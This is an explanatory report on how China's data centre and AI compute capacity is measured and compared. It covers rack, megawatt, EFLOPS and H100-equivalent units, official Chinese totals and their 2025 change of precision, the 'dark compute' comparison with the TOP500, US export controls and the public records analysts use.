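# China's data centre capacity: how outsiders measure and rate it

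## What does data centre capacity mean, and in which units is it compared?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses many computers along with the power supply, cooling and network connections they need. Banking, video streaming and messaging depend on data centres, as does artificial intelligence, because companies train and run large AI models on thousands of chips at once. China has the world's second-largest data centre market, after the United States, but published estimates of its capacity differ by as much as fifteenfold. They differ partly because outsiders cannot easily observe some of the facts, and partly because analysts measure capacity in buildings, racks, megawatts, calculations per second or chips, often without converting between these units.

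### Inside the building

The smallest working part of a data centre is the server, a computer without screen or keyboard that holds processors, memory and storage. Technicians mount servers in a rack, a metal cabinet that supplies them with electricity and links them through a network switch. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, describes how power gets from the grid to the rack. High-voltage current arrives at a converter or, on a large site, a dedicated substation, and a central distributor passes it on to the equipment. Batteries cover power failures of a few minutes, and diesel generators cover longer ones. The servers turn the electricity into heat, which air or water carries to chillers or cooling towers. Computing hardware uses roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the power, and cooling uses most of the rest. The survey concentrates on the United States and Europe,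 so it is only a rough guide to Chinese sites.

AI data centres differ from ordinary ones in their chips. Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, to which AI servers add accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Huawei's Ascend series that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Training a model spreads one job over thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging results, so the links between them have to be very fast. AI data centres also use far more power in a given space. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips, the company's leading product of 2022, can draw 10.2 kilowatts. Huawei says in a white paper that AI data centres are moving towards dense racks and liquid cooling.

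An AI data centre is one or more nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator that house chips specialised for AI, and "AI compute" is the calculating capacity of those chips alone. This capacity is hard to separate in practice because many buildings hold both AI and general-purpose equipment, and Pilz and Heim warn that the two kinds of cluster are housed in similar data centres and comparable servers. Chinese policy does separate them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) treats "intelligent compute" separately in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, and official schemes sort sites into smart computing centres, general data centres and supercomputing centres.

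Several kinds of organisation own or use data centres in China. The three state telecom carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run many data centres, use part of the space for their own cloud services and rent out the rest. Colocation landlords such as GDS and VNET provide the hall, power and cooling, and tenants install their own computers. The internet companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are the largest) build their own data centres and also rent from the carriers and landlords. Huawei designs chips, runs a cloud business and builds its own sites; Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity* lists it alongside ByteDance as a holder of big project clusters in Inner Mongolia. Local governments also sponsor computing centres, often for AI. Because a landlord knows how many megawatts a site has and its tenant knows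 how many chips are installed there, both may announce capacity for the same hall, and an analyst who adds up their announcements may count it twice.

### Sites and racks

Counting sites is the simplest method and the least informative. Pilz and Heim estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of at least 0.1 megawatts, about a fifth of them in China. Only 110 to 225 worldwide exceed 100 megawatts, so one entry in such a list can be a thousand times the size of another. The definition of a site is also unclear, and a campus of eight buildings can be listed once or eight times. One Chinese selection scheme, reproduced in English by the University of Vienna project ReConnect China, addresses this by requiring clear ownership, a defined physical boundary, and independent power and cooling.

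Chinese authorities mostly count capacity in "standard racks". A standard rack is an accounting unit, usually equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so a physical cabinet rated at 10 kilowatts counts as four. The selection scheme's minimum of 3,000 standard racks thus corresponds to 7.5 megawatts. China had more than 8.1 million standard racks in use by 2023, according to Energy Partnership's *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in Chinas data centres*. At 2.5 kilowatts each, that is about 20 gigawatts.

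Some sources don't follow the convention. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, a consultancy's list, gives a planned one-gigawatt site at Zhongwei in Ningxia about 50,000 "standard racks", or 20 kilowatts each. These must be physical cabinets, because at 20 kilowatts each the national total for 2023 would be 162 gigawatts, more than three times what Pilz and Heim estimated that year for the power consumption of all the world's data centres. A rack figure without a stated power per rack can be wrong by a factor of eight for this reason alone. Even a correct figure doesn't show what the racks contain, or whether they contain anything, since the selection scheme requires only 60 per cent of them to be filled.

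### Megawatts

Most international comparisons use electrical power. Pilz and Heim consider it one of the most useful stand-ins for computing capacity, because operators hardly ever publish the performance of their hardware. The difficulty is that a site has at least two power figures. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Total facility power adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else. The link between them is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

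PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A perfect building would have a PUE of 1.0. If hardware takes 70 to 90 per cent of the electricity, PUE lies between about 1.4 and 1.1. Industry Asia Pacific reports that China's limit is 1.25 for new very large projects and 1.2 for those in the national hubs. At a PUE of 1.25, a site with 100 megawatts of total power has 80 megawatts of IT power, so mistaking the total for IT power overstates IT power by a quarter. The conversion is approximate because PUE is normally calculated from a year's energy use, and cooling needs more power on a hot afternoon.

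PUE measures the efficiency of the building but not of the computers inside it, so a data centre full of outdated chips can score very well. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 432* (2025) reports that China's planners also want data centres to reach "internationally advanced" levels of computing work per unit of energy by 2030.

A megawatt figure also needs a date and a stage of construction. The Zhongwei project appears in lists as one gigawatt, but its developer plans to build it in phases of 400, 300 and 300 megawatts and to finish in 2028. Capacity is the maximum power a site can draw, and a 100-megawatt site may draw half of that in an ordinary week.

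### Calculations per second

Data centres use power to do arithmetic, which is usually measured in floating-point operations per second. National totals are given in exaflops (EFLOPS), each a billion billion operations per second. An EFLOPS figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The same chip can do more operations per second at lower precision, because each operation needs less circuitry and less data. Scientific simulations such as weather models traditionally need 64 bits, and much other computing uses 32. AI can work with less precise numbers, so developers commonly train models at 16 bits, and increasingly at 8, and often run the finished models at 8 bits or fewer.

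A chip's rated speed depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and at ordinary 32-bit precision, 989 trillion at 16 bits, and roughly twice that at 8. The rating is about thirty times as high at 8 bits as at 64, so a 64-bit supercomputer ranking can't be meaningfully compared with an 8-bit AI total.

To get round this, analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). The newsletter ChinaTalk, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, follows the method of the research group Epoch AI:

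H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

On this scale Nvidia's B200 counts for about 2.5. ChinaTalk's totals imply about 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 0.34 for the older 910B.

### One site in every unit

A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of total facility power and a PUE of 1.25 has 80 megawatts of IT power. In Chinese statistics it counts as one data centre and 32,000 standard racks. None of these figures depends on which chips the owner buys.

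Suppose the owner buys H100s. Eight of them share a 10.2-kilowatt server, so each accounts for 1.275 kilowatts, and 80 megawatts will run about 62,700. At four servers to a cabinet, they would fill only about 2,000 cabinets, so the number of standard racks can differ widely from the number of physical ones. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated speed gives 4 EFLOPS at 64-bit or 32-bit precision, 62 at 16-bit and 124 at 8-bit.

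*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the power and 16-bit performance of the other chips. An H100 alone is a 700-watt chip, so the rest of the server adds about 82 per cent to that. The table below applies the same proportion to every chip.

| | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Nvidia B200 (2024) | Ascend 910B (2022) | Ascend 910C (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
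| Power of the chip alone (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 400 | 700 |
| Power with its share of the server (kilowatts) | 1.28 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| Chips in 80 MW of IT power | 62,700 | 43,900 | 109,800 | 62,700 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 989 | 2,250 | 376 | 752 |
| Whole site, EFLOPS at 16 bits | 62 | 99 | 41 | 47 |
| H100e per chip | 1 | 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Whole site, H100e | 62,700 | 109,800 | 36,900 | 48,200 |

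With 2024 chips and the same electricity, the Nvidia site has a little over twice the AI compute of the Huawei site. A single Nvidia B200 is three times as fast as a Huawei 910C but draws more power, so comparing single chips overstates the gap between two sites with the same megawatts.

The table's weak point is its assumption that Huawei's servers have the same overhead as Nvidia's. If Huawei's systems needed a fifth more power per chip, the 910C site would drop from 47 to 39 EFLOPS. All the chip counts are also somewhat high, because storage and the network between servers need power too. Newer chips from either company would change the ratios.

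These are all peak ratings, which no chip sustains. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about three quarters of the nominal figure. They also cite the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which found that the 910C delivers about 60 per cent of the H100's performance. They apply that percentage to the H100's nominal rating, which gives 593 trillion. If DeepSeek was comparing the 910C with what an H100 achieves in practice, the result is nearer 435 trillion, and the 910C falls well short of its 0.77 rating on the H100e scale.

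### What H100e leaves out

An H100-equivalent is the ratio of a chip's peak arithmetic performance to that of an H100. It excludes memory, networking and software, which matter more than arithmetic for some chips.

Nvidia's H20 is the standard example. Nvidia designed it for China, to fit under American export limits on computing performance, and it has about 15 per cent of the H200's. It therefore counts as 0.15 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at serving models, meaning running finished models to answer users' requests, because it has more memory bandwidth. This is the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its calculating circuits. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits occupies 70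 gigabytes. The H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it can make at most 47 such passes a second, while the H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second and can make 57. Each pass needs only about 140 billion operations, so even the H20's limited computing capacity is mostly unused.

That advantage has limits, because operators usually serve many users in one pass, reading the parameters once for the whole batch. With large enough batches, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, as it is in most training. H100e is therefore a fairer measure of a country's ability to train models than of its ability to run them. With 910Cs, the invented site has 77 per cent of the H100 site's arithmetic but, on Blablová and Rahman's figures, 97 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

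The scale also leaves out networking entirely. Before the H20, Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one full H100e because it does arithmetic at the same speed. In a large training run, the slower links would leave chips waiting for data. Huawei's own hardware has this problem too. According to Blablová and Rahman, its Unified Bus, the custom network that joins 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system, reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's equivalent.

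The effect of software is harder to quantify. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's CANN, which developers described in 2025 as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei was sending engineers to large customers to help move their code to CANN, and many Chinese teams kept their scarce Nvidia chips for training and ran finished models on Ascends. For these reasons, a stock of Ascend chips is less useful than a stock of Nvidia chips with the same total in H100e, though how much less is a matter of judgement, and the gap shrinks as Huawei's software improves.

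### Export controls

The United States has required licences to export its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the limits several times as Nvidia redesigned its products to fit under them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has officials consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case and presume denial for anything stronger. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, a licence has also been required for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Existing services have 90 days to obtain one. Even the permitted trade has stopped for now. Nvidia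 announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200-generation chips to China, and Beijing has restricted their import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

These rules use their own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is below the January rule's ceiling of 21,000, while the B200's 36,000 is above it. The January rule also caps memory bandwidth, which partly corrects the weakness that the H20 exposed in measures based only on arithmetic. The November rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s, or one megawatt of IT power at the invented site.

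## What do China's official totals and the international rankings say?

Chinese officials announce a national total for computing capacity every few months, usually in EFLOPS. The latest total was 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. It refers to "intelligent compute", the official name for AI compute. The headline figure in mid-2024 was 246 EFLOPS, but the two can't be compared because in early 2025 officials changed both what the headline figure covers and the numerical precision used to measure it.

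### The official series

Until the end of 2024 the headline total covered all computing: general-purpose servers, AI servers and supercomputers. MIIT put it at 230 EFLOPS for the end of 2023. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a yearbook from the ministry's research academy, specifies that this figure is at 32-bit precision. By June 2024 the total was 246 EFLOPS, including just over 76 of AI compute, according to *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024). By the end of that year it was 280, including 90 of AI compute, according to ministry figures reproduced by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Neither source gives a precision, but both totals continue the 32-bit series smoothly.

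In 2025 officials began to use AI compute alone as their headline figure. The ministry put it at 748 EFLOPS for March, more than eight times the figure of 90 EFLOPS for three months earlier. For June, CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025) gives 788 EFLOPS and labels it as 16-bit. The head of the National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, rounded this to 780 in a speech that August, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

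The total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to both the agency's annual report, summarised in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and MIIT's five-year plan for the industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that a vice-minister announced 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March 2026, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) adds that this figure is also at 16 bits. For June, TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS and annual growth of 177 per cent. That growth rate implies 788 EFLOPS a year earlier, so the newer series has used the same unit since at least mid-2025.

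| Date | All computing, EFLOPS | AI compute, EFLOPS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 230 | – | 32-bit |
| June 2024 | 246 | 76 | not stated, apparently 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | 280 | 90 | not stated, apparently 32-bit |
| March 2025 | – | 748 | not stated, apparently 16-bit |
| June 2025 | – | 788 | 16-bit |
| September 2025 | – | about 1,054 (from the growth rate to September 2026) | as above |
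| End of 2025 | – | 1,590 | not stated, same series |
| March 2026 | – | 1,882 | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | – | 2,185 | not stated, same series |
| September 2026 | – | 2,592 | not stated, same series |
| 2030 (target) | – | 9,800 | not stated |

The jump from 90 to 748 must come almost entirely from the change of precision, because China could not have installed seven times its existing national stock in one winter. An H100 is rated about 15 times as high at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit precision, and an H20 between three and four times as high, so a mixed stock could well average eight times, which is about the size of the jump. An estimate from the market research company IDC also supports this explanation. IDC put China's AI compute in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS, as the journalist 谷 reported in February 2025. That is eight times the ministry's 90 for the same year and close to the ministry's figure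 for the following March.

On this reading, the 76 EFLOPS of June 2024 would have been about 610 at 16 bits, and AI compute grew by roughly 30 per cent in the year to June 2025. Comparing 788 directly with 246 gives a threefold rise instead, and comparing it with 76 gives a tenfold rise.

### The doubling of late 2025

The newer series also contains an odd jump. After that slow year, the total doubled in six months, from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 in December. The growth rate reported for September 2026 implies a total of about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025, so about 536 were added in the last quarter of 2025 alone. None of the next three quarters added more than 407.

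In the report that 谷 describes, IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, but the official figure was 53 per cent higher. IDC's forecast for 2028 was about 2,782 EFLOPS, which the official total had nearly reached by September 2026.

Some of the surge is probably real, since Chinese companies were buying chips as fast as they could get them. But officials were also getting better at tracking existing capacity. CGTN reports that a national monitoring platform had connected 1,370 EFLOPS by spring 2026, nearly three quarters of the official total. In September the ministry announced that it now monitored computing power across the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If sites enter the statistics when they connect, some of the recorded growth is older equipment that officials had not counted before.

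Sales data make this more plausible. CAICT cites IDC's finding that customers in China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024. Even if the average chip was no faster than an H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, those purchases would add up to 400 EFLOPS. The official AI total rose by about 30 EFLOPS in the year to June 2024, or perhaps 240 at 16 bits. The comparison is rough, because many of the accelerators may have been small, cheap cards and chips sold in December don't run until spring. Still, it suggests that the official count missed a good deal of hardware in 2024 and has since been catching up. If so, growth of 146 or 177 per cent is an upper estimate of how fast China is adding AI compute.

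The 2030 target looks less ambitious when compared with recent growth. Going from 1,590 to 9,800 EFLOPS in five years requires annual growth of 44 per cent. From September 2026, China would need to add an average of 424 EFLOPS a quarter, slightly more than the 407 it added in the quarter just ended. The plan also calls for clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators. It doesn't specify the numerical precision used for the 9,800 EFLOPS figure, and a switch to 8-bit ratings would roughly double the rated performance of many chips.

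### How CAICT compiles its totals

CAICT publishes a larger figure than MIIT's alongside the ministry's own. For 2023 it gives 230 EFLOPS "from the infrastructure side", which is the ministry's number for data centres in use, and 435 EFLOPS "from the device side", which is CAICT's estimate. Both are nominally at 32-bit precision. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives 140 and 202 EFLOPS for 2021 on the same two measures.

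The device-side estimate starts from sales. For general-purpose and AI servers separately, CAICT adds up six years of shipments:

computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped that year × average performance of a server that year)

It then adds supercomputers, using public rankings and manufacturers' data. In 2023 the three parts were 140.4 EFLOPS of general computing from 21.9 million servers, 289.4 EFLOPS of AI compute from 1.14 million AI servers, and 5.1 EFLOPS of supercomputing.

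This method counts servers in company basements and small machine rooms that a survey of data centres would miss. It also counts machines that are still in boxes, and it assumes that every server works for exactly six years. CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), the first in the series, put the total for 2020 at 135 EFLOPS. That total excludes personal computers and phones, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

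The weakest step is the conversion of AI servers to 32-bit performance. Spread over 1.14 million servers, 289.4 EFLOPS comes to about 254 trillion operations per second each. Eight A100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, deliver only 156 trillion at ordinary 32-bit precision, and much of a stock going back to 2018 would have been slower. CAICT's conversion therefore seems to give higher figures than the chips' own 32-bit ratings. It may halve the 16-bit figure. If so, CAICT's device-side total and the ministry's total use "32-bit" in different senses, which would help explain why CAICT found 289 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2023 when the official count six months later was 76. The conversion also affects CAICT's forecast that AI compute would pass 1,000 EFLOPS by 2026. The official total did pass 1,000, but it uses a different unit and a different method of counting.

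CAICT's estimates are also one basis for ranking China second in the world. They put the United States at 41 per cent of global computing power in 2023 and China at 31 per cent. For AI compute alone, the United States had 43 per cent and China 33 per cent, but CAICT's figures for 2021 gave China 45 per cent and the United States 28 per cent. Those shares, applied to CAICT's world totals, imply that American AI compute grew nearly sixfold in two years while China's grew less than threefold. American companies bought enormous numbers of H100s in 2023, when export controls barred the chips from China. But a stock built up over six years rarely changes that fast, and a revision of the underlying shipment data would produce the same shift. CAICT also combines these totals with other indicators in an index that rates China's provinces.

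### What the reporting bodies stand to gain

MIIT sets the computing targets, and the totals that measure progress towards them come from the ministry or the academy under it, so the ministry benefits from large numbers. There is no sign in the arithmetic, though, that the change of unit in 2025 was meant to hide a missed target. According to 刘, the goal for 2025 was more than 300 EFLOPS in total, with AI making up 35 per cent. Dividing the 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 by eight gives about 200 EFLOPS at 32 bits. Adding the 190 EFLOPS of general-purpose and supercomputing capacity from a year earlier brings the total to about 390, so China would have met both parts of the goal easily.

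Local governments have a stronger motive, because many of them sponsored AI data centres and a new centre adds its full rated capacity to the regional total whether or not anyone uses it. CAICT finds that use varies widely, singles out centres led by local governments and state-owned investors, and describes a habit of favouring construction over operation. These findings show that officials have rewarded building, but they aren't evidence that officials reported capacity that doesn't exist.

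Regional figures are less consistent than national ones. Shenzhen's total of more than 62 EFLOPS in early 2025 included sites still under construction. The 2022 policy known as Eastern Data, Western Compute steers data centres to designated regions through eight national hubs. CAICT cites 215.5 EFLOPS for these hubs in the first quarter of 2025, of which 80.8 per cent, or 174 EFLOPS, was AI compute. That was less than a quarter of the national AI total at the time. A year later CGTN reported that the hubs held over 80 per cent of the national total, or at least 1,500 EFLOPS. This almost ninefold increase is too large to be explained by construction. The boundaries probably changed, since "hub" can mean a designated cluster of a few sites or the whole region around it, including cities as large as Shanghai.

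Some owners have reason to report too little. A company with Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of American export controls would be reluctant to list them on a government platform, and the large internet companies treat the size of their clusters as a trade secret. These motives counter the pressure to report too much, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

IDC isn't a disinterested check on the officials either, because its co-author Inspur was the largest seller of AI servers in China in 2023 and gains when customers believe that demand is soaring. The two companies' newest report credits AI agents with pushing China's computing power to "unprecedented heights", in the words of China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026).

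### The official total in H100s

Because the current series is at 16 bits, dividing it by the H100's 16-bit rating converts it into chips:

1,882 EFLOPS ÷ 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.9 million H100s

The September total of 2,592 EFLOPS comes to about 2.6 million, and the 2030 target to 9.9 million. These figures are calculated from the official totals but are not official statistics, and they depend on several assumptions.

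The conversion mainly assumes that operators report ordinary peak ratings. Nvidia also advertises a rating twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros, arranged in a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. If operators reported that rating, 1,882 EFLOPS would be only 950,000 H100s. The conversion also assumes that the count is complete and free of duplicates. It leaves out offshore compute, the chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. H100-equivalents are usually based on 8-bit ratings, so a 16-bit conversion differs from them slightly, by about a tenth for the Nvidia and Huawei chips compared earlier.

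The national total of 1,882 EFLOPS equals the capacity of 1.9 million H100s, but it could come from 2.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, 5 million of the older 910B, or 12.7 million H20s. The total doesn't distinguish between these stocks, although they would differ greatly in how well they could train a large model. Independent analysts start by counting chips instead.

### The "dark compute" story

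On 21 April 2026, MIIT announced its total of 1,882 EFLOPS at a press conference. A South China Morning Post story, republished in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, then compared this figure with China's entries on the TOP500, an international list of supercomputers. The ministry's total was more than 6,000 times as large, and unnamed experts spoke of a "dark pool" of computing power.

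The story's baseline was about 0.31 EFLOPS (1,882 divided by 6,000) for all of China's listed machines together. That figure is not comparable with the ministry's total, because the TOP500 ranks scientific supercomputers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, while the ministry adds up the 16-bit ratings of AI chips. For an H100, that difference alone makes the rating 15 times higher.

The story acknowledges that the two figures are "not directly comparable" and that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 on the TOP500's standard. It gives no source for this range, which matches dividing by 16 and by 8. If China's stock were all H100s, the figure would be 127. Its real stock would score much lower, because many of its chips are very slow at 64-bit arithmetic. The H20, for example, performs about one trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 148 trillion at 16 bits. If the ministry's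 1,882 EFLOPS came entirely from H20s, the TOP500 figure would be about 13.

Even 13 EFLOPS is 40 times the baseline. The remaining gap exists because the TOP500 includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them and submit a benchmark result, which companies that run AI data centres mostly don't do. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site, filled with H100s, has a theoretical 64-bit performance of about 4 EFLOPS. That is more than twice the score of El Capitan, the American machine that led the list in November 2025 with about 1.8 EFLOPS, yet the site would probably never appear on the list. The same comparison would give the United States a huge "dark" pool too.

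The word "dark" also doesn't quite fit a total that a vice-minister read out to reporters. But the ministry doesn't break the total down, so outsiders can't tell which chips it includes, who owns them or where most of them are. The United States is no more open at the national level. According to The Star, it publishes no official total for AI compute, because private companies own most of the equipment and measure it in different ways.

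### The TOP500 and LineShine

The TOP500's organisers publish a new ranking every June and November. To enter, a supercomputer's owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision, and submits the speed achieved. A score is more reliable than a national total in one respect, because it measures the speed a machine reached rather than adding up its chips' rated speeds. America's Frontier was the first machine to publicly pass 1 EFLOPS, scoring 1.102 in 2022.

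Chinese institutions used to take part eagerly in the Top500 list of supercomputers. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as geopolitical tensions rose and the United States tightened export controls. An entry could expose those involved to American restrictions because it names a machine's owner, manufacturer and processor, and American officials had by then already put several Chinese supercomputing centres on an export blacklist.

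In November 2025 China's fastest listed system scored below 0.1 EFLOPS, but there was good evidence that the country had much faster machines. CAICT describes a quantum computer simulation that sustained 4.4 EFLOPS on a Sunway supercomputer and won the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the field's highest awards, in 2021. The simulation used lower precision than Linpack, so the two speeds aren't equivalent, but the difference in precision can't account for a more than 40-fold gap. CAICT also estimated that China had 5.1 EFLOPS of supercomputing capacity at 32 bits in 2023. Halving that figure to approximate 64-bit performance still gives several times the combined capacity of China's listed systems.

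In June 2026, a Chinese system called LineShine took first place. It had to beat El Capitan's roughly 1.8 EFLOPS, so it was at least 18 times as fast as the best Chinese machine on the previous list. A gap that large confirms that China's low position had reflected what its institutions chose to submit. LineShine's result also shows that a Chinese team can get a very large number of processors to work together on one problem, which is hard and also useful for AI.

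It shows much less about AI compute. Linpack needs fast 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers hardly use, and a 64-bit score can't be converted into a 16-bit one unless you know which processor the machine uses. Some supercomputers run mainly on general-purpose processors and gain little speed at lower precision, while others use the same accelerators as AI data centres. One machine is also small compared with a country's total computing capacity. On paper, 27,000 H100s match 1.8 EFLOPS at 64 bits, while the official total for March 2026 was equivalent to 1.9 million H100s.

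LineShine is also a useful test of the "dark compute" ratio. If China's other entries did not change, the country's listed total rose from about 0.31 EFLOPS to more than 2.1, and the gap between that total and the ministry's 2,185 EFLOPS for the same month fell from 6,000-fold to about 1,000-fold. One team's decision to submit a result would thus have cut the ratio by five sixths, in a quarter when China's AI compute grew by 16 per cent.

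### Ten times as many data centres?

Another common comparison is that the United States has about ten times as many data centres as China. It usually comes from the commercial directory Cloudscene, whose country totals also appear on the statistics portal Statista. In 2025 Cloudscene listed roughly 5,400 sites in the United States and 450 in China, a ratio of twelve to one.

Cloudscene is a directory that helps customers find space and network connections to buy, so a Chinese state carrier that serves domestic customers has far less reason to appear in it than an American colocation company. Pilz and Heim's worldwide estimate implies that China has 2,000 to 6,000 sites, of which the directory would cover 8 to 23 per cent.

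Official rack figures also make the count of 450 data centres hard to believe. CAICT reports 10.85 million standard racks in use in June 2025, or about 27 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. Across 450 sites, that would be an average of 60 megawatts each, which is implausible when so few sites anywhere exceed 100 megawatts.

Even a complete list would be a poor guide to AI capacity, because the count depends on the minimum size the compiler sets. CAICT counted 60 "intelligent computing centres" in China at the end of 2023, including only those with at least 500 AI chips. 刘 reports that half a year later, researchers at China Telecom counted more than 250, but included sites under construction. The ministry's count for June 2026, reported by TechNode, was 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each. Together, those sites hold at least 520,000 chips, equivalent to 1,040 centres at CAICT's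 500-chip minimum.

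## What can outside analysts see in China, and what can they not?

Analysts study individual sites to learn what the national totals leave out, using satellite images and documents that owners, builders and local authorities have made public. There are usually fewer public documents about a Chinese site than about a large American one, and most are in Chinese. Foreigners have lost access to some of them since 2022.

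### The paper trail of an American site

Epoch AI keeps a database of large AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Its staff typically learn of a site from the news or a company announcement and then look for permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' combined power is a first estimate of peak demand. This estimate works less well for the very largest sites, where backup capacity is increasingly far below peak demand. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

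OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how much an analyst can gather. Epoch AI has six sources on its power capacity, some reporting it directly and others giving estimates based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The developer, Crusoe, had published the site's power capacity and number of chips in an environmental and social impact report. For another Crusoe site in Texas, Epoch AI used a tax abatement agreement, a contract in which a local government gives up some tax to attract the project. Grid operators also report large new customers, and Elon Musk has posted details of xAI's data centres on X.

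American documents have gaps too. Local governments differ in what they put online, and a permit describes a plan that the owner may change. The user of a site is often secret, because AI developers rent from cloud companies under private contracts. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

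| Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and environment | Building, water and air-quality permits, often online; they give planned buildings and generators | Energy and environmental reviews; publication varies by place |
| Power supply | Grid operators' reports and utilities' filings with state regulators | State grid companies' plans and spending, seldom individual customers |
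| Tax and subsidies | Some agreements for single sites | Provincial policies, rarely with amounts per project |
| Securities filings | Detailed accounts from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with little on single sites | Accounts from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and some landlords, but not ByteDance |
| Tender notices | Rare, because most buyers are private | Common for state-backed buyers; some give chip models and numbers |
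| Company statements | Frequent for flagship sites | Often a performance total without chip type or precision |
| Local press and officials | Developer, location, planned size, disputes | Investor, location, planned investment, racks or servers |

### Tenders, reviews and announcements

Chinese tender notices can reveal more about a data centre's computers than American air-quality permits, because some specify the chips. In 2025 Bloomberg's journalists used tenders, investment documents and company filings to identify 39 planned data centres with a total of 115,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which American rules barred from China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, 80,500 of the chips were meant for one county in Xinjiang. The energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting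 with 250.

These documents record what buyers wanted, but they don't prove that the chips arrived. They also cover only part of the market, because Chinese law requires open tendering mainly for state-funded projects and public works. A private company that buys chips for its own use doesn't have to publish anything.

Energy reviews are the nearest Chinese counterpart to the air-quality permit. The authorities review any new project that will use more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A data centre with a steady load of 0.6 megawatts exceeds that threshold. Many projects also need an environmental assessment. If a local authority publishes its decision with the expected electricity use, an analyst can divide that figure by the 8,760 hours in a year to get the average power. A project expected to use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year would draw 100 megawatts on average.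 Only some authorities publish such decisions, and there is no good count of how many are available.

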